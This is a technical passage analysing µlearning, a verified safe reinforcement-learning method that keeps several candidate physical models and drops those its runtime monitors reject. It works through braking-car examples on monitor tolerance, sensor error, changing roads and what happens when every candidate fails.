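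Theorem 2 is one of the two statements that the safety proof showed are preserved from step to step. Like that proof, it relies on a model monitor that never rejects a change the accurate model allows, a condition that can be difficult to meet when sensors are noisy.

To prove the corollary, suppose the list contains k wrong models. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, the agent removes a model with probability at least er at each step where a safe distinguishing action exists.

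1. By the condition, such an action exists as long as a wrong model survives. Every step up to that point therefore has a chance of at least er of removing a model.
2. By Theorem 2, the model that goes is never m\*. After k removals at most, no wrong model is left.
3. If a wrong model is still there after n steps, fewer than k of those steps removed one. The probability of this is at most the probability of getting fewer than k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability er:

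   Σ C(n, j) · erʲ · (1 − er)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

4. The number C(n, j), which counts the ways to choose j tosses out of n, is at most nʲ. The factor (1 − er)ⁿ shrinks exponentially. Each of the k terms therefore tends to 0, and so does the sum.

A dropped model never returns, so the surviving set reaches {m\*} with probability one and stays there. (The sum printed in the preprint of the 2019 paper lacks the factor C(n, j), but the conclusion is the same.)

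The same counting argument proves Theorem 3 for a single wrong model m. While m remains, each step has a chance of at least er of removing some model, though not necessarily m. Since there are only k wrong models, m is removed by the kth removal at the latest.

By the same argument, the agent waits at most 1/er steps on average for each removal, so it takes at most k/er steps on average until only m\* remains. With nine wrong models and er = 0.2, that is at most 45 steps, or 22.5 seconds for a car that decides twice a second. After 100 steps, the chance that any wrong model is still on the list is below one in a thousand.

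This limit assumes that each experiment removes only one model. In the braking example, one experiment removes all the wrong models, so the expected wait is at most 1/er, or five steps, even with a thousand clearly different candidates for b.

### How often the condition holds

The condition requires a safe distinguishing action in every state. Even the braking car does not meet it, because when the car is standing still, braking does nothing under any model and speeding up has the same effect under all three.

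The proof also holds under a weaker assumption, that states with a safe distinguishing action keep recurring as long as a wrong model remains. The limit k/er then applies only to steps at which the agent has such an action, so time at a red light doesn't count. A car that has no informative action in half its steps needs up to 90 steps on average instead of 45.

Sometimes the agent cannot cause the event that would rule out a wrong model. In the pedestrian example, the agent can tell the two models apart only when the pedestrian steps to one side, and nothing the car does makes this happen. In such cases, the theorem gives no limit on how long it takes to rule out the wrong model.

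Models with a disturbance can be harder to rule out, because each predicts a range of results instead of a single one. Suppose one candidate allows braking rates from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s² and another from 4.3 to 5.3 m/s². If the brakes deliver 4.4 m/s² every time, every measurement fits both. A prediction method that returns only the middle of each range, 4.0 and 4.8 m/s², would still classify braking as an experiment. The agent would then brake in at least one step out of five for the whole drive without ruling out either model. To avoid this, the agent could give up on an experiment after a fixed number of failures, or compare the ranges instead of their midpoints.

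### An experiment that ends all further experiments

Removing a model whenever possible does not guarantee that the agent ends up with as few models as it could have. Fulton and Platzer show this with a small example. In the notation of the car model, its parts are:

```
init  ≡ t = 0 ∧ x ≥ 0
ctrl  ≡ x := 0  ∪  (?(t = 0); x := 1)
plant ≡ {x' = F, t' = 1}
safe  ≡ x ≥ 0
```

The controller sets x to 1 or to 0, and x then changes at the rate F. The clock t never restarts, so the test ?t = 0 allows the choice x := 1 only before any time has passed. The three candidates are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x. All three are safe, because x starts at 0 or 1 and never decreases while time passes. Half a second after the first choice, they predict these values of x:

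| First choice | F = 0 | F = 5 | F = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.65 |
| x := 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

If the agent starts with x := 1, the three models predict different outcomes, so the agent keeps only the true one. If it starts with x := 0 and the true model is F = 0 or F = x, it rules out F = 5 but keeps the other two. From then on the only available action is x := 0, and both remaining models predict that x stays at 0 forever under that action, so the agent can no longer tell them apart.

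Each first choice rules out at least one model, so an agent with locally active experimentation may take either. Theorem 3 does not apply, because after the first step no state has an action that distinguishes F = x from F = 0.

An agent that always picks the action that would remove the most models would choose x := 1 here. With other lists, however, this rule may lead to states where the remaining models look alike. To be sure of the best final result, the agent would have to plan several steps ahead over pairs of a state and a set of remaining models, like the pairs van der Vegt and colleagues use for finite systems.

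Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that locally active experimentation need not converge to a minimal set of models, but they consider it an effective heuristic on their examples. The evidence of its effectiveness is weak, because the agent can hardly avoid making the informative experiment in their cruise control task. The comparison with their older single-model method also doesn't show how much the elimination rate adds to the basic algorithm.

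### Which leftover models matter

In the example with F = 0 and F = x, ruling out one of the two remaining models would not give the agent any new choice, because both have the same controller and so allow the same actions.

A wrong model is also harmless if it allows every action the true model allows. On a wet road, the candidate with b = 8 allows every action that the one with b = 4 allows, so the agent gains nothing by ruling out b = 8. Only ruling out b = 2 gives it more freedom. On snow, the true model is the strictest of the three, so no experiment can give the agent more freedom.

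The elimination rate does not reflect this because it counts every removal as progress. A more selective agent would experiment only if the result might remove a surviving model that forbids something the others allow. *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) describes a similar idea from control engineering, objective-oriented identification, which first reduces uncertainty in the parts of a model that matter most for the control task. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey of the wider field, gives a related warning that narrowing down the set of possible systems with more experiments does not guarantee a better answer about the property the engineer cares about.

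A strict wrong model is a problem when the agent can falsify it only by taking an action the model forbids. Suppose a car on a winding mountain road can speed up, brake gently at 1 m/s² or brake fully. Gentle braking slows the car equally on snow and on a dry road, because it stays within the tyres' grip on both. Full braking would reveal the grip, but in a bend on snow it could make the car slide off the road, so the snow model forbids it there.

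If the road is dry but the agent hasn't yet ruled out the snow model, it can't safely do so until it reaches a straight stretch. Speeding up and gentle braking have the same effect under both models, and the snow model allows full braking only on straight stretches. Until then, the car has to plan as if it could only brake gently, so at 10 m/s it needs 65.8 m of clear road before it may speed up, although 12.8 m would be enough. On a road with no straight stretch, this restriction lasts for the whole drive, however high the elimination rate.

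µlearning cannot avoid this loss without giving up its guarantee. While the snow model survives, the agent has no observation to show that full braking is safe, and if the road really were covered in snow, the same test would send the car off it. The designer can help by adding a safe source of information. If the snow model includes the condition that the road temperature is below 5 °C, and the car has a thermometer, a reading of 15 °C contradicts the model without any manoeuvre.

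### Safe experiments on unknown systems

Control engineers have long studied system identification, the task of choosing inputs that reveal the dynamics of an unknown system. Informative inputs are often vigorous, which conflicts with safety. *Control-Oriented System Identification* notes that the input sequences proposed by some iterative methods may not obey any safety conditions, which limits their practical use. Even when an engineer knows which state and input would be informative, steering the system there safely is still difficult.

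*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses the same worst-case rule as µlearning, but with infinite sets of candidate models. The state must stay in a safe region for T steps under every system that belongs to the initial set and fits the data so far. For linear systems and T = 1, the paper gives an algorithm that either recovers the true dynamics safely or certifies that this is impossible. The algorithm needs at most n runs for a system with n state variables.

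Even in a system with one variable, the agent may identify the true model or be unable to rule out any model safely, depending on the candidates. Suppose the next state is a·x, where a is an unknown number between −4 and 4, and the state must stay between −10 and 10. Starting at x = 2.5 is safe because the next state is at most 10 in absolute value for every possible a. If the next state is 2.5, then a = 1, and every starting state between −10 and 10 is safe. If a could be any real number, only x = 0 would be a safe start, and the next state would be 0 for every a, so the agent could never safely learn anything about a.

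Safe experiments are easier in linear systems because the agent can scale up the response to a small input to predict the response to a large one. This doesn't work for tyre grip, because gentle braking doesn't show where the grip ends. The method also learns from runs that start in chosen states, but a car on the road cannot simply start at a chosen speed and distance.

µlearning has no counterpart to the certificate of impossibility. For a finite list and a system with finitely many states, a designer could compute one. The program would list every state that the agent can reach by actions that all candidates allow, and check whether any of these actions distinguishes the models that matter. If none does, the designer knows before the first drive that the agent will stay restricted.

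A line of research called dual control treats each input as having two purposes, controlling the system and learning about it. Liu and Khosravi developed a method of this kind for stable linear systems whose response to inputs is unknown. At each step, their controller plans several inputs ahead by minimising

J − ω·I

where J is the predicted cost of the control task, I measures how informative the resulting data will be, and the weight ω sets the balance between them. It applies the first input, measures the result, updates its estimate of the system and plans again. The set of plausible systems starts out wide and contracts as data arrive, so the controller can gradually become less cautious. Feng and colleagues' numerical bounds tighten in a similar way.

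The weight ω has a similar role to the elimination rate, but it also accounts for how much an experiment would reduce performance. An agent with er = 0.2 brakes at random moments, whether or not braking is convenient. A controller that weighs performance against information would tend to test the brakes when it has to slow down anyway. If ω is too small, however, the controller may never experiment. Liu and Khosravi also describe a strategy that adds small random changes to the input, for which they guarantee that the uncertainty about the parameters shrinks over time. In µlearning, the random choice with probability er has the same function.

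Liu and Khosravi's method also keeps the controller from running out of allowed actions. Each plan must end in a set of states from which the controller can find another acceptable plan, and the method recomputes this set as the estimate improves. They prove that a plan therefore exists at every step, whereas Fulton and Platzer assume that an allowed action is always available.

In return, the method guarantees safety only with high probability. The allowed chance of a violation decreases with each update so that the total over the whole run stays small. The method also adds a requirement that the system be stable, meaning that the effect of each input dies away by itself. A car's position is not stable in this sense, because after one push on the accelerator, a car without friction keeps moving towards the obstacle until someone brakes.

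## Can the true model be thrown out by mistake, or stop being true?

µlearning never takes back a model it has dropped, so one wrong rejection removes the accurate model for good, and the safety theorem no longer applies. What follows depends on the other candidates. If they all fail as well, the agent at least knows that something is wrong. If a more permissive candidate survives, the agent goes on taking actions that this candidate allows, with no sign that they are unsafe.

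### Monitors that reject too much

The safety proof needs a model monitor that accepts every change the accurate model allows. Fulton and Platzer's definition guarantees only that the model allows every change the monitor accepts. A monitor that always returned false would satisfy this definition, but it would remove the accurate model after the first step.

The definition comes from ModelPlex, which supervises a machine that has one model and a verified fallback action. The definition suits that setting because a needless alarm makes the machine brake when it could have driven on, but a missed deviation can cause a crash. In µlearning, a needless alarm is the more dangerous error because it discards a constraint that was keeping the car safe, while a wrong model that stays too long only restricts the agent.

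ModelPlex starts from a diamond formula that exactly describes the model's state changes. Mitsch and Platzer accept as a monitor any simpler formula that is equivalent to it or implies it. The monitor is exact if every simplification preserves equivalence, and conservative if some step yields only an implication. The µlearning theorem has no condition that excludes conservative monitors, although Fulton and Platzer warned in 2018 that such monitors can raise false alarms.

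For the braking car, replacing the loop with a single round is the only simplification that doesn't produce an equivalent formula. It makes the monitor reject a change that took two rounds, which is harmless as long as the monitor runs in every round. Turning choices into "or", solving the equations of motion and eliminating quantifiers all produce equivalent formulas.

In the car model with a disturbance, a monitor can be correct but conservative. The exact monitor checks whether some disturbance w between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s² explains the measured change. A formula that checked only w = 0 would imply the exact one, so it would also be a correct monitor. But if the brakes delivered 3.8 m/s² instead of the nominal 4, this monitor would reject the accurate model the first time the car braked.

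When a differential equation has no solution that the prover can handle, Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, replace the exact motion with a region that the safety proof has shown to contain it. One example is the obstacle that circles the origin, whose position involves sines and cosines. Its monitor could check only that x² + y² has stayed the same. That monitor would accept an obstacle that circled too fast or backwards, but the safety proof never relied on the obstacle's speed. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the loop invariant stays true as long as a monitor of this kind accepts. Such monitors also suit µlearning because the accurate model's motion never leaves its region, although some wrong models survive longer.

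A designer who wants the µlearning theorem to hold can therefore either derive the monitors using only equivalence steps or prove separately, for each candidate model, that its monitor accepts everything the model allows.

### How much tolerance the monitors need

The exact monitor for the car contains equations such as v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺, which real readings almost never satisfy. A monitor therefore needs some tolerance, and the size of that tolerance determines how long µlearning keeps the accurate model.

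Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects the accurate model in 0.1% of steps. The chance that the model survives 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A car controller that acts twice a second takes 1,000 steps in just over eight minutes. To have a 99% chance of keeping the model for an hour's drive, the monitor's false rejection rate would have to be about one in 700,000.

A tolerance that is slightly too tight can lead to a crash. If a speedometer is accurate to within 0.3 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.6 m/s, so the deceleration measured over half a second can be off by 1.2 m/s². If the designer has given each candidate a tolerance of only 1 m/s², measurement error alone can rule out the true model.

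1. The road is covered in snow, and the car is 28 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. It brakes for half a second at 2 m/s² and slows to 9 m/s.
2. The speedometer shows 10.3 and then 8.7 m/s, which looks like a deceleration of 3.2 m/s².
3. The candidate with b = 2 accepts only 1 to 3 m/s², so the agent drops it. The candidate with b = 4 accepts 3 to 5 m/s² and survives.
4. The car is now 23.25 m from the obstacle, and the surviving model allows it to speed up.
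5. Half a second later it is 18.5 m away at 10 m/s and needs 25 m to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

With a tolerance of 1.2 m/s², no reading within the speedometer's limits could have removed the accurate model. The candidate with b = 2 would be kept for measured decelerations of 0.8 to 3.2 m/s², and the one with b = 4 for 2.8 to 5.2 m/s². These ranges overlap, so a measured deceleration of 3 m/s² would rule out neither, and the agent would have to brake again to tell them apart.

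Braking for longer gives a more precise measurement of the braking rate, because the speedometer's error stays the same while the change in speed grows. If each reading is accurate to within Δ, two candidates whose braking rates differ by g can always be told apart once the car has braked for more than 4Δ/g seconds. With Δ = 0.3 m/s, that is 0.6 seconds for rates of 2 and 4 m/s², and 2.4 seconds for 4 and 4.5 m/s². For 4 and 4.1 m/s² it is 12 seconds, which is longer than the roughly five seconds the car takes to stop from 20 m/s.

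Many sensors have no firm limit on their error. If the error in each speed reading follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the deceleration measured over half a second has a standard deviation of about 0.28 m/s². The table treats the steps as independent.

| Tolerance | False rejections per step | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.73 m/s² | 1% | 0.004% |
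| ±0.93 m/s² | 0.1% | 37% |
| ±1.38 m/s² | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

A wider tolerance slows the elimination of wrong models. A candidate whose braking rate is wrong by exactly the tolerance fails in about half of all braking steps, and one closer to the truth fails less often. In this example, widening the tolerance by 50% raises the accurate model's chance of being kept from 37% to 99.9%. The gain may be smaller with real sensors, which tend to produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts.

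µlearning allows the agent to keep a model that has failed, so the agent could also, for example, drop a candidate only after several failures in a row. Two failures would not be enough, because one bad reading spoils both the step that ends with it and the step that begins with it. Requiring three failures delays each removal by at least one second for a car that decides twice a second.

### Building measurement error into the monitor

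In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer assume that a reading never differs from the true value by more than a known Δ, and they leave it to other software to detect faulty sensors and correct outliers. Their first monitor checks whether the model can lead from some value within Δ of the old reading to some value within Δ of the new one. For the braking car's speed, this becomes

|v̂ − bt − v̂⁺| ≤ 2Δ

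where v̂ and v̂⁺ are the two readings and t is the time between them. With Δ = 0.3 m/s and t = 0.5 s, this is the tolerance of 1.2 m/s² from the example. The monitor only looks for some possible explanation, so it accepts whenever the accurate model produced the motion and the sensors kept within their limits.

The controller must allow for every value consistent with the reading. At a reading of 10 m/s, the car may be travelling at 10.3 m/s, so with b = 4 m/s² the controller must allow 13.3 m for stopping instead of 12.5 m.

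This monitor compares only consecutive readings, so small deviations can add up unnoticed. Mitsch and Platzer proved that after n steps the true value may be up to 2Δ(n + 1) away from what the model predicts. In one of their examples, Δ is 0.1 and an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model assumes stays at 0.5. The speed starts to drift at step 6, but the monitor raises no alarm until step 8, when two consecutive readings differ by more than 0.2.

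Their second monitor keeps a range of possible true values. At each step it shifts the range by the change the model predicts and keeps only the part within Δ of the new reading. If nothing is left, the model has failed. Suppose the true braking rate is 4 m/s², the monitor belongs to a candidate with b = 4.5, and the readings happen to be exact.

| Time | Reading | Range predicted with b = 4.5 | Range within 0.3 of the reading | What remains |
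|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20 m/s | | 19.7–20.3 | 19.7–20.3 |
| 0.5 s | 18 m/s | 17.45–18.05 | 17.7–18.3 | 17.7–18.05 |
| 1.0 s | 16 m/s | 15.45–15.8 | 15.7–16.3 | 15.7–15.8 |
| 1.5 s | 14 m/s | 13.45–13.55 | 13.7–14.3 | nothing |

The candidate fails after 1.5 seconds of braking, but the first monitor would accept it at every step because a measured deceleration of 4 m/s² is within its limits of 3.3 to 5.7 m/s².

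The history also helps the controller. Suppose the car can only just stop from the highest speed that the reading permits. It brakes, and the next reading is 0.3 m/s too high. A controller that relies on this reading alone must allow for a speed 0.6 m/s above the true one, and at that speed the stopping condition fails. If the controller instead uses the history to keep a range of possible speeds, the top of the range falls by at least the predicted amount in every braking step, so the stopping condition stays true.

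In µlearning, the agent would have to keep a separate range for each candidate, since each predicts a different change. A disturbance in the model widens the range again at every step. With W = 0.5 m/s² and half-second steps, it widens by 0.25 m/s in each direction.

Mitsch and Platzer tested the monitors in simulations that included a water tank and a train. The monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect, even with random disturbances to the actuators, but misclassified some steps when sensor errors were simulated. The accompanying theorems cover a single model with a fallback controller. For µlearning, the safety proof would have to track a set of possible states instead of one known state, and every surviving model would have to allow the chosen action in every one of those states.

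### What a camera has to deliver

The monitors take distances and speeds as input, but a camera produces images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* presents VSRL, a system that uses an object detector to extract positions from the images. Before the agent starts to learn, its designers train the detector on synthetic images, made by pasting a picture of each object onto a background in many positions and rotations. During learning, a controller monitor checks each action against the detected positions. The learner receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that depend on objects the detector does not recognise.

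The safety theorem for VSRL rests on these assumptions:

- The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position.
- The designer knows an upper limit on the number of such objects.
- The starting state is safe, and safe actions always lead to states where another safe action exists.
- The models of the environment and of the controller are correct.

The proof accounts for the detector's error with a safety margin. If the detected positions of the agent and the obstacle are each off by at most ε/2, a controller that keeps the detected gap above ε keeps the real gap above zero.

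The VSRL experiments used four simple two-dimensional simulations. Over at least four runs, the median number of unsafe actions during training ranged from 3,733 to 13,983 across the environments for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and was zero for VSRL. The objects were easy to recognise, so the results provide little evidence that a detector would stay within ε on a dark road in the rain. The paper suggests testing the detector against adversarial images next.

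A detector that overlooks a pedestrian violates the first assumption, because this error cannot be measured as a distance. µlearning would not detect the error either. If the pedestrian is missing from the state, every candidate model may allow the car to drive on, and every prediction about the car's own motion is still correct, so no model monitor fails.

A detector that confuses two pedestrians causes the opposite problem. Each pedestrian's recorded position jumps by several metres, which no model of walking allows, so the agent drops every candidate, including the accurate one. VSRL has no model monitor, so it would not lose its constraints this way, but it also could not detect that its model was wrong.

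Speed and deceleration are harder to measure than position. Suppose a camera locates the car ahead to within 0.5 m every half second. A speed calculated from two images can be off by up to 2 m/s, and a deceleration calculated from three images can be off by up to 8 m/s², so the agent could not tell whether the car was braking at 2 or 8 m/s². Taking the three images two seconds apart would reduce the maximum deceleration error to 0.5 m/s², but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 2.5 seconds, before the third image.

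### From the proof to the running code

Even with accurate sensors, a programming error can remove the accurate model. A misplaced sign in one of Fulton and Platzer's hand-translated monitors could have made the accurate model fail the monitor's check at every step.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built the verified pipeline that Fulton and Platzer mention as a remedy. It turns a verified hybrid system model into executable controllers and monitors. The machine's safety then depends only on whether its physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check while it runs. The work uses three theorem provers, KeYmaera X, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL. Bohrer and colleagues verified KeYmaera X's reasoning in Isabelle/HOL to reduce the software that users have to trust. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware.

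The proofs are about real numbers, but computers round. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so a monitor that checks for exact equality can fail because of rounding alone. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes proofs about interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper bounds on its exact value. A comparison can then come out true, false or undecided.

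µlearning needs different rules for undecided comparisons in its two monitors. If a controller monitor cannot decide whether an action is safe, the agent should reject the action. If a model monitor cannot decide whether a change of state fits, the agent should keep the model. A compiler that treated every undecided comparison as a failure would be right for the first monitor but could drop the accurate model because of the second.

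Even with verified monitors, the µlearning code that combines the monitors and removes models from the list would need its own proof. The learner would not need one, because the monitors check its choices.

Every candidate for the braking car also requires a control round to last at most T = 0.5 seconds. If the computer is busy and one round takes 0.51 seconds, all the candidates fail at once, although the road and the brakes have not changed.

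### When the road changes

An accurate model has to describe every change of state during the whole run. If the road is dry for ten minutes and then covered in snow, no candidate with a fixed braking rate is accurate throughout. The agent was right to drop the snow model on the dry road, but it needs that model again once it reaches the snow.

The model monitors detect the problem too late, as in the wet-road crash with a single model. Suppose only the dry-road model is left, and the car is 38 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, where this model still allows it to speed up. If the road turns to snow at that point, the car needs 100 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

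Fulton and Platzer's rule of restoring the full list of candidates at the end of each subtask is a partial solution. Each subtask becomes a new µlearning run, and the safety theorem applies to it from its first state. The agent does not know which model will be accurate, so this state has to satisfy the initial conditions of all the restored models. If end is the condition under which a subtask finishes, the designer has to prove

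end → init

for every model that the next subtask may need. This formula contains no programs, so the proof is a matter of arithmetic that the designer can complete before the car drives.

Fulton and Platzer tested the rule in their simulation of an intersection followed by a crosswalk. What the agent learned about the other car at the intersection does not help with the pedestrian, so it starts the crosswalk subtask with every model available.

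The condition on end limits how fast the car may leave the intersection. Suppose the crosswalk begins 15 m after the intersection and the candidates include the snow model. The car can then leave at no more than 7.7 m/s, because its stopping distance on snow from that speed is 7.7²/(2 · 2), or about 15 m. With only the dry-road model, it could leave at 15.5 m/s.

The simulated pedestrian follows one of the designer's models, and the environment changes only between subtasks. The test therefore shows that the rule works when the designer knows where changes will happen. It does not cover changes in the middle of a subtask, such as a road icing over.

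The safety proof also lets the agent return a dropped model to the list at any step if the current state satisfies that model's initial condition. The restored model can only forbid actions, so the other models' guarantees still hold as long as at least one action is allowed by all the models. For example, a car on an open road could restore the snow model every few minutes and brake briefly to rule it out again.

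An agent close to an obstacle may have to slow down before it can restore a model. In the earlier run on a wet road, after 1.5 seconds the car was 14.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. It would have needed 25 m to stop on snow. If it brakes on the wet road from there, it first meets the snow model's condition at 4 m/s, 4 m from the obstacle. If the snow begins before that, restoring the snow model will be too late for the car to stop in time.

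Restoring discarded models more often shortens the time in which the agent is unprepared for a change. But an agent that restored every model at every step would have to satisfy the snow model's condition at all times, so it would drive as if the road were always covered in snow.

Kwon and colleagues' method never eliminates a model, so it does not face this choice. A neural network that had almost no influence on the predictions on a dry road can regain influence when the road is snowy, although the method needs some observations from the snowy road before its predictions improve.

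## What should the agent do when every candidate has been ruled out?

µlearning restricts the learner only through the candidates that remain. When the last candidate fails, the published program lifts every restriction, and the learner may press any pedal.

### What the published program does

In the notation used earlier, Fulton and Platzer's program selects the permitted actions with this line:

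```
allowed := all actions a for which cm(s, a) is true in every survivor
```

The learner may take an action only if every surviving model allows it. If no models survive, every action meets this condition. The program doesn't check for this case and continues without an error. Because it only removes models, the learner stays unrestricted for the rest of the episode. If some models survive but have no allowed action in common, the learner has nothing to choose from.

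The safety theorem assumes that one candidate is accurate, so ruling out every candidate does not contradict it. Fulton and Platzer also proved that an accurate model never leaves the surviving set. An empty set therefore means that no candidate was both accurate for the whole run and free of false alarms from its monitor. It doesn't show the cause, which may be weaker brakes than anyone expected, one bad sensor reading, or a control round that lasted too long. After a bad reading, the old envelopes are still right and dropping them is the worst response, but if the brakes are weaker than expected, following the old envelopes may be dangerous.

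### Too late or just in time

Suppose the car from the earlier examples is 28 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, and the candidate models have b = 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The candidate with b = 2 permits only braking, so the car brakes for half a second. The table compares an icy road, where the brakes deliver 1 m/s², with a road where they deliver 3 m/s².

| After half a second of braking | b is really 1 | b is really 3 |
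|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9.5 m/s | 8.5 m/s |
| Distance to the obstacle | 23.1 m | 23.4 m |
| Distance the car really needs to stop | 45.1 m | 12.0 m |
| Distance it needs according to b = 2 | 22.6 m | 18.1 m |

All three candidates fail in both cases, because they predicted speeds of 9, 8 and 6 m/s. On ice, the car will hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s even if it keeps braking. Braking could not have prevented the collision even at the start, when the car needed 50 m to stop and had 28 m. With b = 3, the car can stop with more than 11 m to spare, and the controller verified for b = 2 would have kept it safe.

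The stopping condition for b = 2 is true in both columns, so checking it would not distinguish the two cases. On ice the car slowed down less than the most cautious candidate predicted, but with b = 3 it slowed down more. A monitor that returns only true or false does not report the direction of the error.

Braking leaves the spare distance unchanged, so the car can still stop if its real braking deceleration b is at least v²/(2d). At a distance d of 28 m and a speed v of 10 m/s, this is about 1.8 m/s². If the brakes deliver less than that, braking cannot prevent a crash, and the car needs to avoid it another way, such as by swerving.

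The agent's own actions can also cause the crash. Suppose the icy road begins 60 m from the obstacle. At 10 m/s the car could stop in time, but all three candidates permit speeding up, since the strictest requires only 35.5 m. Half a second later, the car is 54.75 m away at 11 m/s and needs 60.5 m to stop. As in the earlier wet-road crash, no monitor fails until the car first brakes, and by then it is too late to stop.

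### Stating a model as an inequality

The candidate with b = 2 fails on the road with b = 3 because it claims that the brakes deliver exactly 2 m/s². Its safety proof doesn't need such a precise claim, since stronger brakes only help. The designer can let the braking rate r take any value from 2 upwards:

```
plant ≡ r := *; ?(r ≥ 2); t := 0;
        {d' = −v, v' = cA − (1 − c)r, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
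```

The controller's test stays the same as for b = 2, because that is the worst case. After a braking round, the model monitor can check two inequalities:

```
0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ v − 2t⁺   ∧   d⁺ ≥ d − vt⁺ + (t⁺)²
```

They require the car to have slowed down at least as much, and to have travelled at most as far, as it would have done at 2 m/s². If the stopping condition d ≥ v²/4 was true before the round, it is also true afterwards:

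v⁺²/4 ≤ (v − 2t⁺)²/4 = v²/4 − vt⁺ + (t⁺)² ≤ d − vt⁺ + (t⁺)² ≤ d⁺

This argument uses only the two inequalities and the old stopping condition, so it holds for any braking force during the round, including one that varied.

With b = 3, the measured speed of 8.5 m/s is below the limit of 9, and the distance of 23.4 m is above the limit of 23.25, so the model is not ruled out. On ice, the speed of 9.5 m/s exceeds the limit, so the model is correctly ruled out. A similar inequality for the accelerator can require the car to accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². The model is then also not ruled out on an uphill road, where the car speeds up more slowly.

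Control engineers validate models in a similar way. They combine a nominal model with bounds on its error, and consider the model falsified if no system within those bounds could have produced the observed data. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) applies this test to models of how a patient's blood pressure responds to the anaesthetic propofol, so that the safety system can restrict the treatment less.

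A candidate that allows any b of at least 2 would make the car drive as if on snow in all weather, as would the earlier candidate that allowed any b from 2 to 8. Candidates with adjacent ranges, such as 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 upwards, avoid this and leave no gap above 2. If b = 3, one braking step leaves only the range from 2 to 4, so the car plans for b = 2. On a dry road, one braking step leaves only the range from 8 upwards.

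The agent can still rule out all of these ranges if the brakes change during the drive. Suppose the brakes fade from 4.2 to 3.8 m/s² as they heat up. The agent first rules out the range from 2 to 4 and later the range from 4 to 8. By then the car may be travelling at 10 m/s and 12.5 m from the obstacle, the shortest distance that range allows at this speed. At 3.8 m/s² it would hit the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s.

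### Letting the learner choose freely

Justified Speculative Control, Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method for a single model, lets the learner take any action once the model monitor detects behavior that doesn't match the model. They argue that when the model is wrong, an action it permits may cause a crash and an action it forbids may prevent one.

Suppose the car's brakes fail completely when it is 28 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. After half a second, the car is 23 m away at the same speed. If the designer verified only braking and speeding up, no envelope allows a swerve, although a swerve that starts at least 12 m away would save the car. Letting the agent choose freely makes the swerve available. But the agent has trained only inside the envelopes, so it has no estimate of what a swerve, or any other newly available action, would do.

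Letting the agent choose freely can also take it from a safe position to an unsafe one. On the road with b = 3, a µlearning agent with no candidates left may speed up twice. It is then 13.9 m from the obstacle at 10.5 m/s and needs 18.4 m to stop.

Justified Speculative Control differs from µlearning in one respect. It keeps its model after a failure and checks it again at every step, so the restrictions return as soon as an observation fits. With the b = 2 model on the same road, this produces an odd pattern:

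1. The car brakes. The result contradicts the model, so the learner is free.
2. The learner speeds up. The result fits the model, so the restrictions return and the car has to brake.
3. Braking contradicts the model again, and the learner is free to speed up again.

After two seconds of this, the car is 10.25 m from the obstacle at 9 m/s and needs 13.5 m to stop. A learner that kept braking would have been safe.

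### The experiments of 2018

Fulton and Platzer tested Justified Speculative Control in a simulation of two cars, where the follower must not hit the leader. The state was the gap and relative speed, both divided into a grid. The follower could brake, speed up or keep its relative speed. They trained one agent with plain Q-learning and another with Q-learning inside the verified envelope, for 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps.

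After training, they ran each policy from every starting state on the grid, except those from which even full braking could not prevent a crash. They classified each run as a crash, falling behind (the follower loses the leader), or steady (neither). In one set of runs the environment matched the model, and in another the gap shrank by 2 units, which the model does not allow, with a probability of 5%.

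| Environment | Training steps | Verified: crash / behind / steady | Plain Q-learning: crash / behind / steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1,000 | 0 / 12,559 / 289 | 10,644 / 2,162 / 42 |
| As modelled | 10,000 | 0 / 12,538 / 310 | 10,462 / 2,291 / 95 |
| As modelled | 100,000 | 0 / 12,375 / 473 | 10,492 / 2,284 / 72 |
| 5% shifts | 1,000 | 3 / 12,539 / 306 | 10,950 / 1,745 / 153 |
| 5% shifts | 10,000 | 7 / 12,502 / 339 | 10,546 / 2,215 / 87 |
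| 5% shifts | 100,000 | 5 / 12,359 / 484 | 10,561 / 2,242 / 45 |

Every row adds up to 12,848 starting states, although the paper's text mentions 20,000 possible ones.

The safety theorem predicts the zeros in the first three rows. With the shifts, the verified agent crashed from at most 7 starting states, and Fulton and Platzer attribute all these crashes to the injected faults.

The comparison with plain Q-learning is weak because the plain learner hardly learned anything. It crashed from more than 80% of the starting states, and a hundred times more training made almost no difference. The verified agent also drove poorly, falling behind from more than 96% of the starting states and staying steady from less than 4%. In the environment that matched the model, it was still steady three to seven times as often as the plain learner. According to the paper's text, the verified agent fell behind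 less often than the plain learner, but the paper's table shows the opposite. Plain Q-learning seldom fell behind because it usually crashed.

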